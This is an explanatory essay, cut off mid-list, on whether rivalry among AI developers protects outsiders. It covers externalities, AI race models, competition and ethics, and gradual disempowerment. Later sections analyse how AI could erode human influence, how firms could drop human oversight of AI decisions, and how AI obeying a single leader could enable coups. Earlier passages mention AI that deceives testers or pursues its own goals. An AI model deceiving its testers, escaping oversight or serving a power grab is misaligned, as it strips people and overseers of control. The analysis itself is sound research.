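# Whether Competition Among AI Developers Protects Anyone Besides Their Customers

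## The claim that rivalry between AI developers protects the public

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. They compete for users, engineers, investors and technical prestige. Many people who worry about AI take some comfort from this competition. They think that if several strong developers keep one another in check, no single developer can dictate terms to everyone else, and the public is safer than it would be under one dominant firm.

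The argument is fairly strong for customers. A customer here means any person or organisation that chooses and uses a developer's product, gives money, personal data or attention in return, and can stop using it. The argument is harder to make for everyone else. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image never chose the image generator that produced it, and she has no subscription to cancel. Rivalry between developers may get her neighbour a cheaper chatbot, but that does not show that it helps her.

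### How competition protects a customer

A firm with rivals has to keep its prices competitive, because its customers can buy elsewhere. AI prices fit this pattern. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) for o3, its best public model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5 that August.

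Quality has improved in the same way. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted seven updates to OpenAI's GPT-4 in under 20 months. In that period OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% and repeatedly released an update soon after a rival had taken first place on a public leaderboard. Without such pressure, a company may withhold new products. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recounts that AT&T, which once held a monopoly on long-distance telephone calls in the United States, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared they would undermine its business.

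The usual terms for this kind of pressure come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can discipline an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could take their money elsewhere.

Someone who never bought the product cannot exit by taking her business elsewhere. This weakens her voice, because the company loses no revenue by ignoring her complaints. Hirschman also saw that exit fails when an organisation's output affects everybody. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school still live in a town that the school helps to shape. Similarly, a customer who cancels an AI subscription is still exposed to the system's effects on the world around him.

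### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone whom an AI product affects and who is no party to its sale or use. Economists call the effect itself an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that a sale imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. Some externalities are welcome. A medical discovery made with AI helps patients who have never used it. The harmful ones fall on several large groups:

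- workers who lose jobs or commissions because an employer or client bought an AI system;
- people whose faces or voices appear in fakes;
- neighbours of data centres, who live with the noise and with the demand on local power and water;
- citizens exposed to accidents and attacks, a group that includes everyone. Goldstein and Salib mention AI that helps terrorists to make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and AI that pursues goals of its own faster than people learn to control it.

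Rivalry between AI developers can lead to a product that helps customers and hurts outsiders such as news publishers. To compete with ChatGPT, Google began in 2024 to answer search queries with AI summaries, and in 2025 it added a chatbot-style mode with far fewer links. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* describes how the person searching gets a quick answer while the newspaper whose reporting supplied it loses the visit and the advertising income. US newspapers' advertising revenue had already fallen from $49 billion in 2006 to $9.7 billion in 2022. More competition between Google and OpenAI would not obviously help newspapers, since Google introduced the summaries in order to compete.

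Most people are both customers and outsiders. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by early 2026, and each of them is an outsider to the AI products that other people use. A graphic designer may subscribe to one firm's chatbot and lose commissions to another firm's image generator. Cancelling her subscription will not bring the commissions back or put pressure on the firm that makes the image generator. If the harm comes from a firm she does buy from, that firm loses only one subscription when she leaves, however large her own loss.

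### The hopeful claim and its holders

The idea that many AIs are safer than few was present at OpenAI's founding. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its December 2015 launch announcement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes the same sentence from OpenAI's website as ending "as is possible safely". The word "safely" no longer appears in that sentence on OpenAI's page.

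*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of dinner conversations in which OpenAI's founders weighed a small number of AI systems under corporate control against a large number of independent ones. They chose the large number because they expected competing systems to act as checks and balances on each other. Elon Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to put AI in as many hands as possible. According to the magazine Elektor, Sam Altman compared AIs to humans, who are mostly good but include the occasional villain, and said that many AIs would probably include the occasional bad one too.

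This claim concerns outsiders as much as customers, since an attacker's victims have usually bought nothing from him. It assumes that defenders with ordinary AI can stop an attacker with ordinary AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* challenges that assumption with a fable in which well-meaning people send every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb, so that no country can monopolise it. This ends the monopoly, but within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. When attack is much easier than defence, distributing a technology widely multiplies attackers faster than it multiplies protection. Whether this applies to AI probably depends on the use. Defenders can patch software against an AI-written attack within days, but vaccinating a population against a new pathogen takes much longer.

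Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have taken up the founders' position. Anyone can copy a downloaded model for free, other firms and researchers can build on it, and the company that made it cannot easily take it back. But in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that downloadable models can make a market look more diverse than it is, and that availability alone may bring no large or lasting benefit.

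A fuller case appears in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI. It compares a world where one project controls AI with a multipolar world with many projects. The essay argues that a single controller might lock in values that much of humanity rejects, and that contests for control would favour the ruthless. One accident or theft could compromise everything, and a deceptive AI would have fewer independent testers to fool. Rival states that expected one project to take over might attack first. The essay grants that many centres of power also bring dangers, including the spread of weapons technology and "multipolar traps", in which each party's self-interest leads to a result that none wanted. It concludes that a multipolar world may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

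The ideal in the Foresight essay is much broader than an ordinary market, though. It is a network of people, institutions and specialised AI systems with shared rules, strong computer security and personal AI agents that bargain on their owners' behalf. A multipolar market requires only several strong rival developers, none of which can dictate to the rest. Four large companies selling similar models would qualify, but they would supply few of the safeguards on which the essay relies.

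Corrigan, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that competition can make the AI industry more resilient. If a few developers all build nearly identical systems, the result is what he calls a "digital monoculture", in which every product shares the same weaknesses and blind spots. Variety limits the damage from any one flaw, which also protects people who use none of the products. This is perhaps the best reason to think competition helps outsiders directly. But the protection comes from differences between the systems, which rivalry does not guarantee. By Corrigan's own account, six well-funded American companies competed for years in the same way, by building ever-larger language models.

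The strongest version of this hopeful claim has three parts. First, a developer that dominated everyone would endanger customers and non-customers alike, and strong rivals are the most dependable obstacle to that dominance. Second, variety among the rivals' systems keeps one failure from affecting them all. Third, so many people use AI that better and cheaper products reach much of the public.

### Three claims that need separating

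The argument that rivalry protects the public combines three claims: that rivalry prevents one actor from dominating, benefits customers, and protects outsiders. People often offer evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Corrigan writes that competition pushes self-interested companies to act in ways that "benefit the broader public", and explains that firms competing for customers lower their prices and improve their products. That shows how customers benefit, but not why a firm would spend money on people who don't buy from it.

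Competition among AI developers can benefit customers without protecting anyone else. Suppose four equally strong developers all sell image generators with weak safeguards. Customers get low prices and good pictures, but a woman shown in a fake image is no better off than she would be under a monopoly. She may be worse off, because she has to persuade four companies to change instead of one. Conversely, a strictly regulated monopolist could overcharge its customers and still treat outsiders well.

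The claim that competition protects customers has the most support, but switching protects them only if some rival offers what they want. When people exchange their data and attention for a service, rivals may compete to exploit them instead. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that publishers and app developers earn about 70% less if they give up advertising based on personal profiles. A firm that gives up that revenue to respect privacy has trouble surviving, and more competitors make survival harder.

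Preventing domination would help outsiders too, since they would also live under the dominant firm. Korinek and Vipra defend competition policy partly on this ground, arguing that if AI came to do most cognitive work, whoever controlled a concentrated market would hold unprecedented political and social power. But preventing domination does nothing about fake images, lost jobs or noisy data centres. Competition among firms also doesn't ensure that people keep their influence, which they could lose step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and the state, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

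Fewer people explicitly defend the claim that competition protects outsiders. OMI comes close in a submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, arguing that a concentrated market leaves consumers with fewer safe models and fewer small models that do less environmental damage, and that concentration also affects the security and resilience of society. More choice does help outsiders if buyers choose the cleaner or safer product, but a buyer who suffers none of the pollution has little reason to pay extra to avoid it, however many models are on offer. US antitrust law, which polices competition, also gives outsiders little weight because it judges harm mainly by what happens to consumers.

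### How competitive the market is

All of this assumes that rivalry will last. Some economists and legal scholars doubt that it will, because AI resembles a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can produce the total output more cheaply than two firms splitting it. Industries with high fixed costs and low running costs are often natural monopolies. Training a leading AI model is very expensive, while using it to answer one more question is cheap.

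Writing in November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among AI developers. Sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers from the first- and fourth-ranked developers preferred the leader's only about 58% of the time. But they also saw a growing force towards monopoly. Spending on computation for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, so a market of any given size could support fewer contenders over time. The market was growing too, and they did not know whether it would grow faster than spending. They also described a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model extends its lead by using that model to build the next one sooner.

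Goldstein and Salib reply that catching up to the leading AI developers can be cheap even when leading is expensive. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending a little over $5 million on the final training of V3, a much better model released in late 2024, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure omits DeepSeek's earlier research. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard halves every eight months, which would bring the cost of a billion-dollar model down to about $125 million in two years. They count three or four firms at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI), with open-weight models about six months behind. In late 2026, several developers were still close together at the frontier, and the best open-weight models still trailed them by months.

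The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the cost of reaching the frontier can rise while the cost of matching last year's frontier falls, and both have happened. A free model six months behind the frontier limits what the leader can charge customers, so Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument about prices. But a six-month lead may be enough for domination if the leader's system is good enough at hacking, weapons design or AI research itself, and the feedback loop could lengthen that lead. Fast followers limit the leader's power only if they can copy its gains about as quickly as it makes them.

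The markets for the chips and cloud computing that AI models depend on are also far more concentrated than the market for the models themselves. According to one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, on which most AI training runs. Rival developers also have financial ties, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib answer that big technology companies do not own or control OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. They concede that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the model market.

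Even if Goldstein and Salib's forecast is right, vigorous competition leaves developers with a great deal of power. They sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% of it as profit, because rivals hold prices down. These firms have no monopoly power, yet Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful". They treat harm to outsiders as an externality, a market failure distinct from concentration, and the remedy they propose is government regulation of the risks, not competition.

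## Economic models of competition when sales harm outsiders

A numerical example illustrates Goldstein and Salib's distinction between a monopoly problem and an externality problem. Suppose two firms sell the same kind of AI product. Each can make a safe version, which costs 12 per customer, or an unsafe version, which costs 10 and does 30 of harm to someone outside the sale. Buyers value either version at 50, and neither version hurts them.

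Both firms start out selling the safe version at 12. If one of them switches to the unsafe version and charges 11, it takes every customer and earns 1 on each sale. The other firm has to switch too or close, and the price then falls to 10. Competition has raised each buyer's gain from 38 to 40, but each sale now costs an outsider 30, up from zero with the safe version.

A monopolist would also choose the unsafe version. It can charge 50 for either one, so it earns 40 on the unsafe version and 38 on the safe one. The outsider loses 30 with or without competition. Competition only determines whether the 40 goes to the buyers or to the monopolist.

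The result changes if buyers dislike harming strangers. Suppose they therefore value the unsafe version at only 45. The safe version at 12 now gives them a gain of 38, compared with 35 for the unsafe version at 10, so the firm that sells the safe one wins the market. A monopolist would also switch to the safe version, because it could charge only 45 for the unsafe one. Under either market structure, the switch happens once buyers' distaste exceeds 2, the extra cost of safety. That is a small fraction of the harm, so mild concern for strangers is enough. But buyers need to know which version is which, and enough of them have to care. If only 40 out of 100 buyers care, competing firms will sell the safe version to those 40 and the unsafe one to the other 60. Laboratory experiments have tested how many buyers behave this way.

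### How a monopoly can reduce harm by selling less

In the example, every buyer purchases at any price up to 50, so a monopolist sells as much as competing firms do. Usually a higher price drives some buyers away. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a monopoly can then harm outsiders less than competing firms would, because it sells less.

Suppose that only the unsafe version exists, and that each unit costs 10 to make and does 30 of harm to outsiders. The keenest buyer would pay almost 50, and each further buyer would pay 1 less. Competing firms charge 10, sell about 40 units and do 1,200 of harm. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 30, so it sells 20 units and does 600 of harm. The best outcome for society is 10 sales, because only ten buyers value the product at more than its full cost of 40, including the harm.

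The monopolist comes closer to 10 than the competitors do, but only because of the numbers chosen. The teaching notes *Monopoly + Negative Externalities* explain that the two distortions cancel exactly when the harm per unit equals the monopolist's markup, which here is 20. If the harm were 5, the monopolist would sell too little. A textbook chapter, *Market Structure and Externalities*, gives the general result that a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful externality, while a non-competitive one may produce too much or too little.

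Competition does better than monopoly once firms have to pay for the harm. With a tax of 30 per unit, competing firms would charge 40 and sell the ideal 10 units. The monopolist, which was already restricting sales, would cut them to 5.

Buchanan's point applies to AI only in part. A monopolist in image generation would probably charge more per image, so people would make fewer fakes. But a monopolist that earned its money from advertising would want as many users as it could get. The risk of a catastrophic accident during development hardly depends on how many subscriptions the developer sells.

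### Why an outsider's risk depends on every seller

A customer can choose a more careful supplier to reduce the risk that her chatbot leaks her files. But an accident that releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid hurts her whichever firm caused it.

Suppose five firms each have a 1% chance of causing such an accident in a given year, and the chances are independent. The probability that all five avoid one is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. If one firm cuts corners and its chance rises to 10%, the probability that all five avoid an accident falls to 0.99 to the fourth power times 0.9, or about 86.5%, and the chance of at least one accident rises to 13.5%.

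A customer who leaves the careless firm can protect her files, but her risk as an outsider stays at 13.5% unless enough other customers leave to make the firm reform or close. Even if the other four firms became completely safe, she would still face a 10% risk from the careless firm.

The calculation assumes that the firms fail independently. If all five shared a single flaw and always failed together, the total risk would be 1%, though the accident might be much worse. The variety that Corrigan favours guards against such a shared failure, but it also creates more separate ways for something to go wrong. The calculation also assumes that each firm adds its own risk. If the risk depended on the total amount of AI in use, dividing the same use among five firms would not increase it.

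### Races to build powerful AI

Race models are meant to explain each firm's carelessness, which the calculation takes as given. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot in the race compared with risk-taking.
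2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

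In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times e. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which with n equal teams happens one time in n. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its own victory riskier.

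The risk is higher when every team knows every other team's skill. The leader then always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. With the same μ and e, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. The risk is greater with five teams because a larger field usually leaves a smaller gap between the top two.

Adding teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams then take the risks while strong ones can be careful, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a disaster risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. With μ at 1, risk-taking counts for more, and extra teams raise the risk from 56% to 72%.

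In this very simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A disaster matters to a team only because it ruins that team's own prospects, so harm to everybody else doesn't affect its choice.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the race in terms of months and computing power. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster capability research brings the lab to the end of this period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research to catch up. A catastrophe at any lab ends every lab's profits.

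| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing labs accept less delay than they would under a common rule, for two reasons. A lab that speeds up counts only its own share of the added danger, and it takes part of the prize from its rivals. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger summed over the whole period) by at least 0.0025. A lab racing two others accepts the month only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of that difference comes from competition for the prize.

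Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how strongly the prize attracts labs so that three labs would match it. The resulting percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. In the table, Gan holds total danger constant for any given research share, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from labs racing harder. If each additional lab also adds danger, labs may race less hard as more join, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case calculated.

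The common rule in this model maximises the labs' joint profits and ignores losses to anyone else. Counting those losses would be a reason to go even slower, although outsiders waiting for AI-designed medicines would have a reason to go faster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models why firms might race towards a catastrophe that would ruin them too. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects winning to have negative value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Similarly, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster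 that all players share cancels out of each player's decision, which then depends on the fear of coming second.

That argument is weaker if one firm's restraint can slow the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing stops being an equilibrium because each firm has too much profit to lose. Unlike in the older model, information about a rival's progress helps, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival to notice and respond. Hidden progress inside the firms makes restraint harder to sustain.

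Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is the most encouraging of the race models, but the restraint it predicts would protect outsiders only from disasters that would also destroy the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted society's losses. A fake-image scandal or a wave of AI-assisted fraud could hurt many people and leave the developer's revenue intact. In the model, where stopping is permanent, two rivals also always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

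### When competition sustains misconduct

In the price example and the race models, firms are indifferent to outsiders, but many real owners and managers care about them. Economists disagree about whether competition weakens that concern, largely because they disagree about how people pay to act on it.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something owners spend their income on. When one manufacturer hires children, its costs and prices fall. Its rivals then earn less and become less willing to spend money on keeping children out of their own factories. The monopolist in the price example could switch to the safe version and still earn 38 per sale, but a competing seller with no profit has none to give up. For the same reason, Shleifer expects moral pressure to work better on a company such as Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit,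 than on an anonymous subcontractor.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) reach a different answer in *The Morality of Markets*. They find that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically firms behave. For example, a safeguard such as a filter on an image generator might annoy customers. When rivals are close, adding the filter drives more customers away, but close rivals also keep profit margins low, so each lost customer costs the firm less. In their model, the two effects cancel exactly.

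This is because a seller can cut its price by enough to make up for the annoyance and keep the same customers. For each sale, it then only has to compare the combined cost of the safeguard and the discount with the value it places on avoiding the harm. The number of rivals doesn't affect that comparison. In the price example, a seller that felt a tenth of the outsider's loss, or 3 per sale, would spend 2 to prevent it.

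Three conditions are necessary: the seller's concern must grow in proportion to the number of units it sells, the cost of behaving well must grow in the same proportion, and prices must be free to move. If a regulator or a platform fixes the price, more competition worsens conduct when buyers like the harmful feature and improves it when buyers dislike it. This exception could matter for AI because many chatbot users pay nothing, so a developer can't easily compensate them for a stricter filter by lowering the price.

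The result also fails when a firm would have to run at a loss to behave well. Suppose only one of the two sellers in the price example has a conscience. The other can sell the unsafe version at 11, and the ethical seller cannot match that price with the safe version, which costs 12. Dewatripont and Tirole find that non-profits and highly ethical suppliers in this position copy their less ethical competitors. They recommend shielding such suppliers from the strongest competition instead of weakening competition policy in general. So they agree with Shleifer about markets where profits have almost vanished, but disagree with him about markets where firms still have a margin.

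*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) adds two distinctions, between kinds of market and kinds of moral dilemma. In dilemmas that call for calculation, a manager considering a little more misconduct weighs the extra profit against the harm and the penalty if caught. When a new firm enters and takes some of the customers, all three shrink together, so the loss of customers alone doesn't change the manager's choice. The effect of competition depends instead on how prices respond. In a mass market, firms cut prices to win customers back. Their margins fall, so they have less to lose if a regulator catches them, and misconduct increases. In a niche market, firms raise prices for their remaining loyal customers, so they have more to lose and behave better.

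Other dilemmas, such as a request to help launder money, provoke an immediate emotional reaction. Thanassoulis treats this reaction as a fixed loss, which a person suffers in full however small the misconduct. A small firm in a crowded market earns too little to make up for that loss, so markets with many small firms stay free of misconduct. In a market with a few larger firms, either no misconduct or widespread misconduct can persist.

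AI developers probably fall on the less reassuring side of both distinctions. Only a few compete at the frontier, and falling prices suggest a mass market. Shortening a test by two weeks creates a small probability of harm to unknown people, which is more likely to prompt a calculation than revulsion. A request to build a tool for making sexual images of children would provoke a much stronger reaction. Applying the model to AI is a guess, since Thanassoulis wrote about finance, and what developers have actually done is better evidence than any model.

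### Models in which competition helps outsiders

Competition can reduce harm to outsiders when the harmful choice is also the expensive one. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models developers that choose how capable to make their AI and a policymaker that decides how much renewable power to provide. A more capable AI needs more electricity, and fossil fuels supply whatever renewables don't. A single developer with wide profit margins may build the most capable system regardless of its power bill. Two competing developers earn less from each improvement, so energy costs affect their decisions more. They may limit their growth to what renewable power can support, which benefits everyone exposed to the emissions.

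Competition brings this benefit only in markets of intermediate size. In a small market only one developer survives, and in a large one both earn enough to keep expanding on fossil power. In one of Gui and Dai's calibrated cases, the market becomes too large at about $170 billion, a level they consider plausible given that AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025. The benefit also depends on the cheaper option being the less harmful one, but in the price example the unsafe version is cheaper.

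Competition can also help when the harm reaches people through a firm's power to set prices. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a retailer that shares information about one customer with an insurer. The insurer also learns about similar people, including some who have never dealt with the retailer. It charges a person 3 if it estimates the chance that she values coverage highly at more than one in three, and 1 otherwise. If the retailer's data about someone similar raises the estimate for one woman from 31% to 37.5%, her price goes from 1 to 3. Others who had been paying 3 may get a discount.

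If many insurers competed perfectly, none could charge her more than it cost to provide the policy, whatever they believed about her, so the externality would disappear. With weaker competition, it would shrink as the insurers' profit margins shrank. More competition among retailers instead of insurers would not have this effect.

The result also covers only one kind of privacy harm. The data in Sun reveal what people are willing to pay, not how much they cost to insure. If the data showed that the woman was likely to fall ill, competing insurers would have a strong incentive to use them. Competition among insurers also would not help someone whose medical history became public.

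Open publication could remove the incentive to race while leaving several developers in business. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This condition is demanding because any delay in publishing gives the discoverer a head start, and labs can keep some of their research private. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

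The slowest way competition could protect outsiders is through economic growth. Shleifer argues that competition spreads misconduct in the short run, but he expects it to improve ethics in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical products and effective law enforcement. Child labour is a reasonable example, since rich countries ban it and can afford to enforce the ban. But this process takes decades, and it only works if society can recover from the harm in the meantime. It would do little for a worker who loses her job next year and would not help the victims of a catastrophe.

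## Whether having many AI developers prevents people from losing influence

If thousands of employers each replace some of their staff with AI, and governments do the same, people may slowly lose the ability to affect how either behaves, even if no firm is reckless and no accident occurs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of this danger. Its scenario doesn't require a takeover, a sudden jump in what AI can do, or AI that disobeys its owner, so it could happen in a market where no developer dominates the others.

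### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on six premises:

1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state shape people's lives. At present they broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.
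3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for laws that let it automate more.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people lose the practical ability to command resources or affect outcomes. In the worst case they can no longer keep themselves alive.

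The first premise is weaker than it may sound. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even the worst regimes needed people to run them, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that this limit disappears once the systems can run without people.

### Influence that comes from being needed

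Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit influence" to mean deliberate steering, such as votes, strikes, boycotts, donations and refusing to work in an industry one disapproves of. Implicit influence requires no intention. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people, so it tends to produce what people want.

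Much explicit influence depends on the implicit kind. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold. A customer's power to leave a bad supplier also depends on having money, which most customers get from wages. Gradual disempowerment could therefore turn customers into outsiders. People who lose their income stop buying, and companies that sell mainly to other automated companies have little reason to care what those people think.

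Implicit influence matters especially to people who aren't customers of AI developers. A nurse who has never used a chatbot has no subscription to cancel, but her hospital needs her work and her government needs her taxes, so neither can ignore her entirely.

### How firms and states could come to need people less

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. A human expert needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay social security contributions for people and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, while few such rules apply to AI. The change could speed up if students and employers expect a profession to disappear, because they would stop investing in training for it, leaving fewer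 skilled people to compete with AI.

Firms may hand over decisions to AI as well as tasks. If an AI can choose suppliers and investments faster than people can check its choices, it is most useful to a firm that doesn't require those checks.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people educated and employed. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can question an illegal order. If AI did these jobs and AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax, governments would have less reason to please or fear their citizens.

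Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial precedent. Oil brings in a lot of money with few workers, so the government can leave most people untaxed. Untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, makes the same comparison.

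Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Other democracies would also have their institutions in place before advanced AI arrived. But the comparison with oil may understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and sufficiently advanced AI could replace them too.

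Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. Suppose a household's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The household can buy twice as much, but its share of all spending has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was, and most businesses will serve other buyers. Elections might continue, but with politicians relying on AI to write laws that few voters could understand.

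In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that a long comfortable period, with cheap goods and better services, would probably come first. He said the danger would come later, when growth made some basic resource scarce again. Kulveit and colleagues also outline a scenario in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task.

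This makes the argument hard to test early. Rising wages and general prosperity are consistent with both the scenario and a future in which nothing goes wrong. The share of income that goes to workers would be a better indicator, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it along with the share of major business decisions that AI makes.

### How competition could speed up the loss

Suppose two delivery companies use AI to plan routes and choose suppliers, and both employ people to review the important decisions. The reviews add 5% to their costs and delay each decision by a day. If one company drops the reviews and cuts its prices, the other must do the same or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure throughout the economy, and expect that companies with strict human oversight will eventually be unable to compete. Dropping the reviews resembles selling unsafe products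 in the economic models, because each company's choice removes only a little of people's influence and no price reflects the loss.

A monopolist would also like to save the reviewers' wages, but it could better afford to keep the reviewers, as in Shleifer's argument about ethical conduct.

Competition among AI developers has a separate effect from competition among the companies that use AI, because it lowers the price of AI. Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour to run and can replace workers in three equally large trades, which pay $40, $20 and $10 an hour. Competing developers would push the price down towards $2, and employers in all three trades would switch to AI. A single developer that had to charge everyone the same price would earn the most by charging just under $40 and selling only to employers in the best-paid trade. It would make about $38 for each hour of work replaced. At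 just under $20, it would sell to two trades but make only about $36 in total from an hour of work in each. At just under $10, it would sell to all three and make about $24.

In this example, as in Buchanan's argument, the monopoly leaves two trades in work because it sells less. This is poor protection, because the monopolist keeps almost all the savings from the trade it automates and would replace all three if it could charge each trade a different price.

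Countries also compete, and a government that kept people in its army and ministries might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. Duvenaud predicts that voters will elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, but that rivalry with other states will stop those politicians from keeping the promise. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would work only if many countries adopted them, because otherwise the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least say.

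### How rivals could stop one group from seizing power

Forethought's main concern is a much faster loss of influence, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to take over a state. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, but they all needed soldiers who were willing to take part. Forethought describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove that need:

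- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone.
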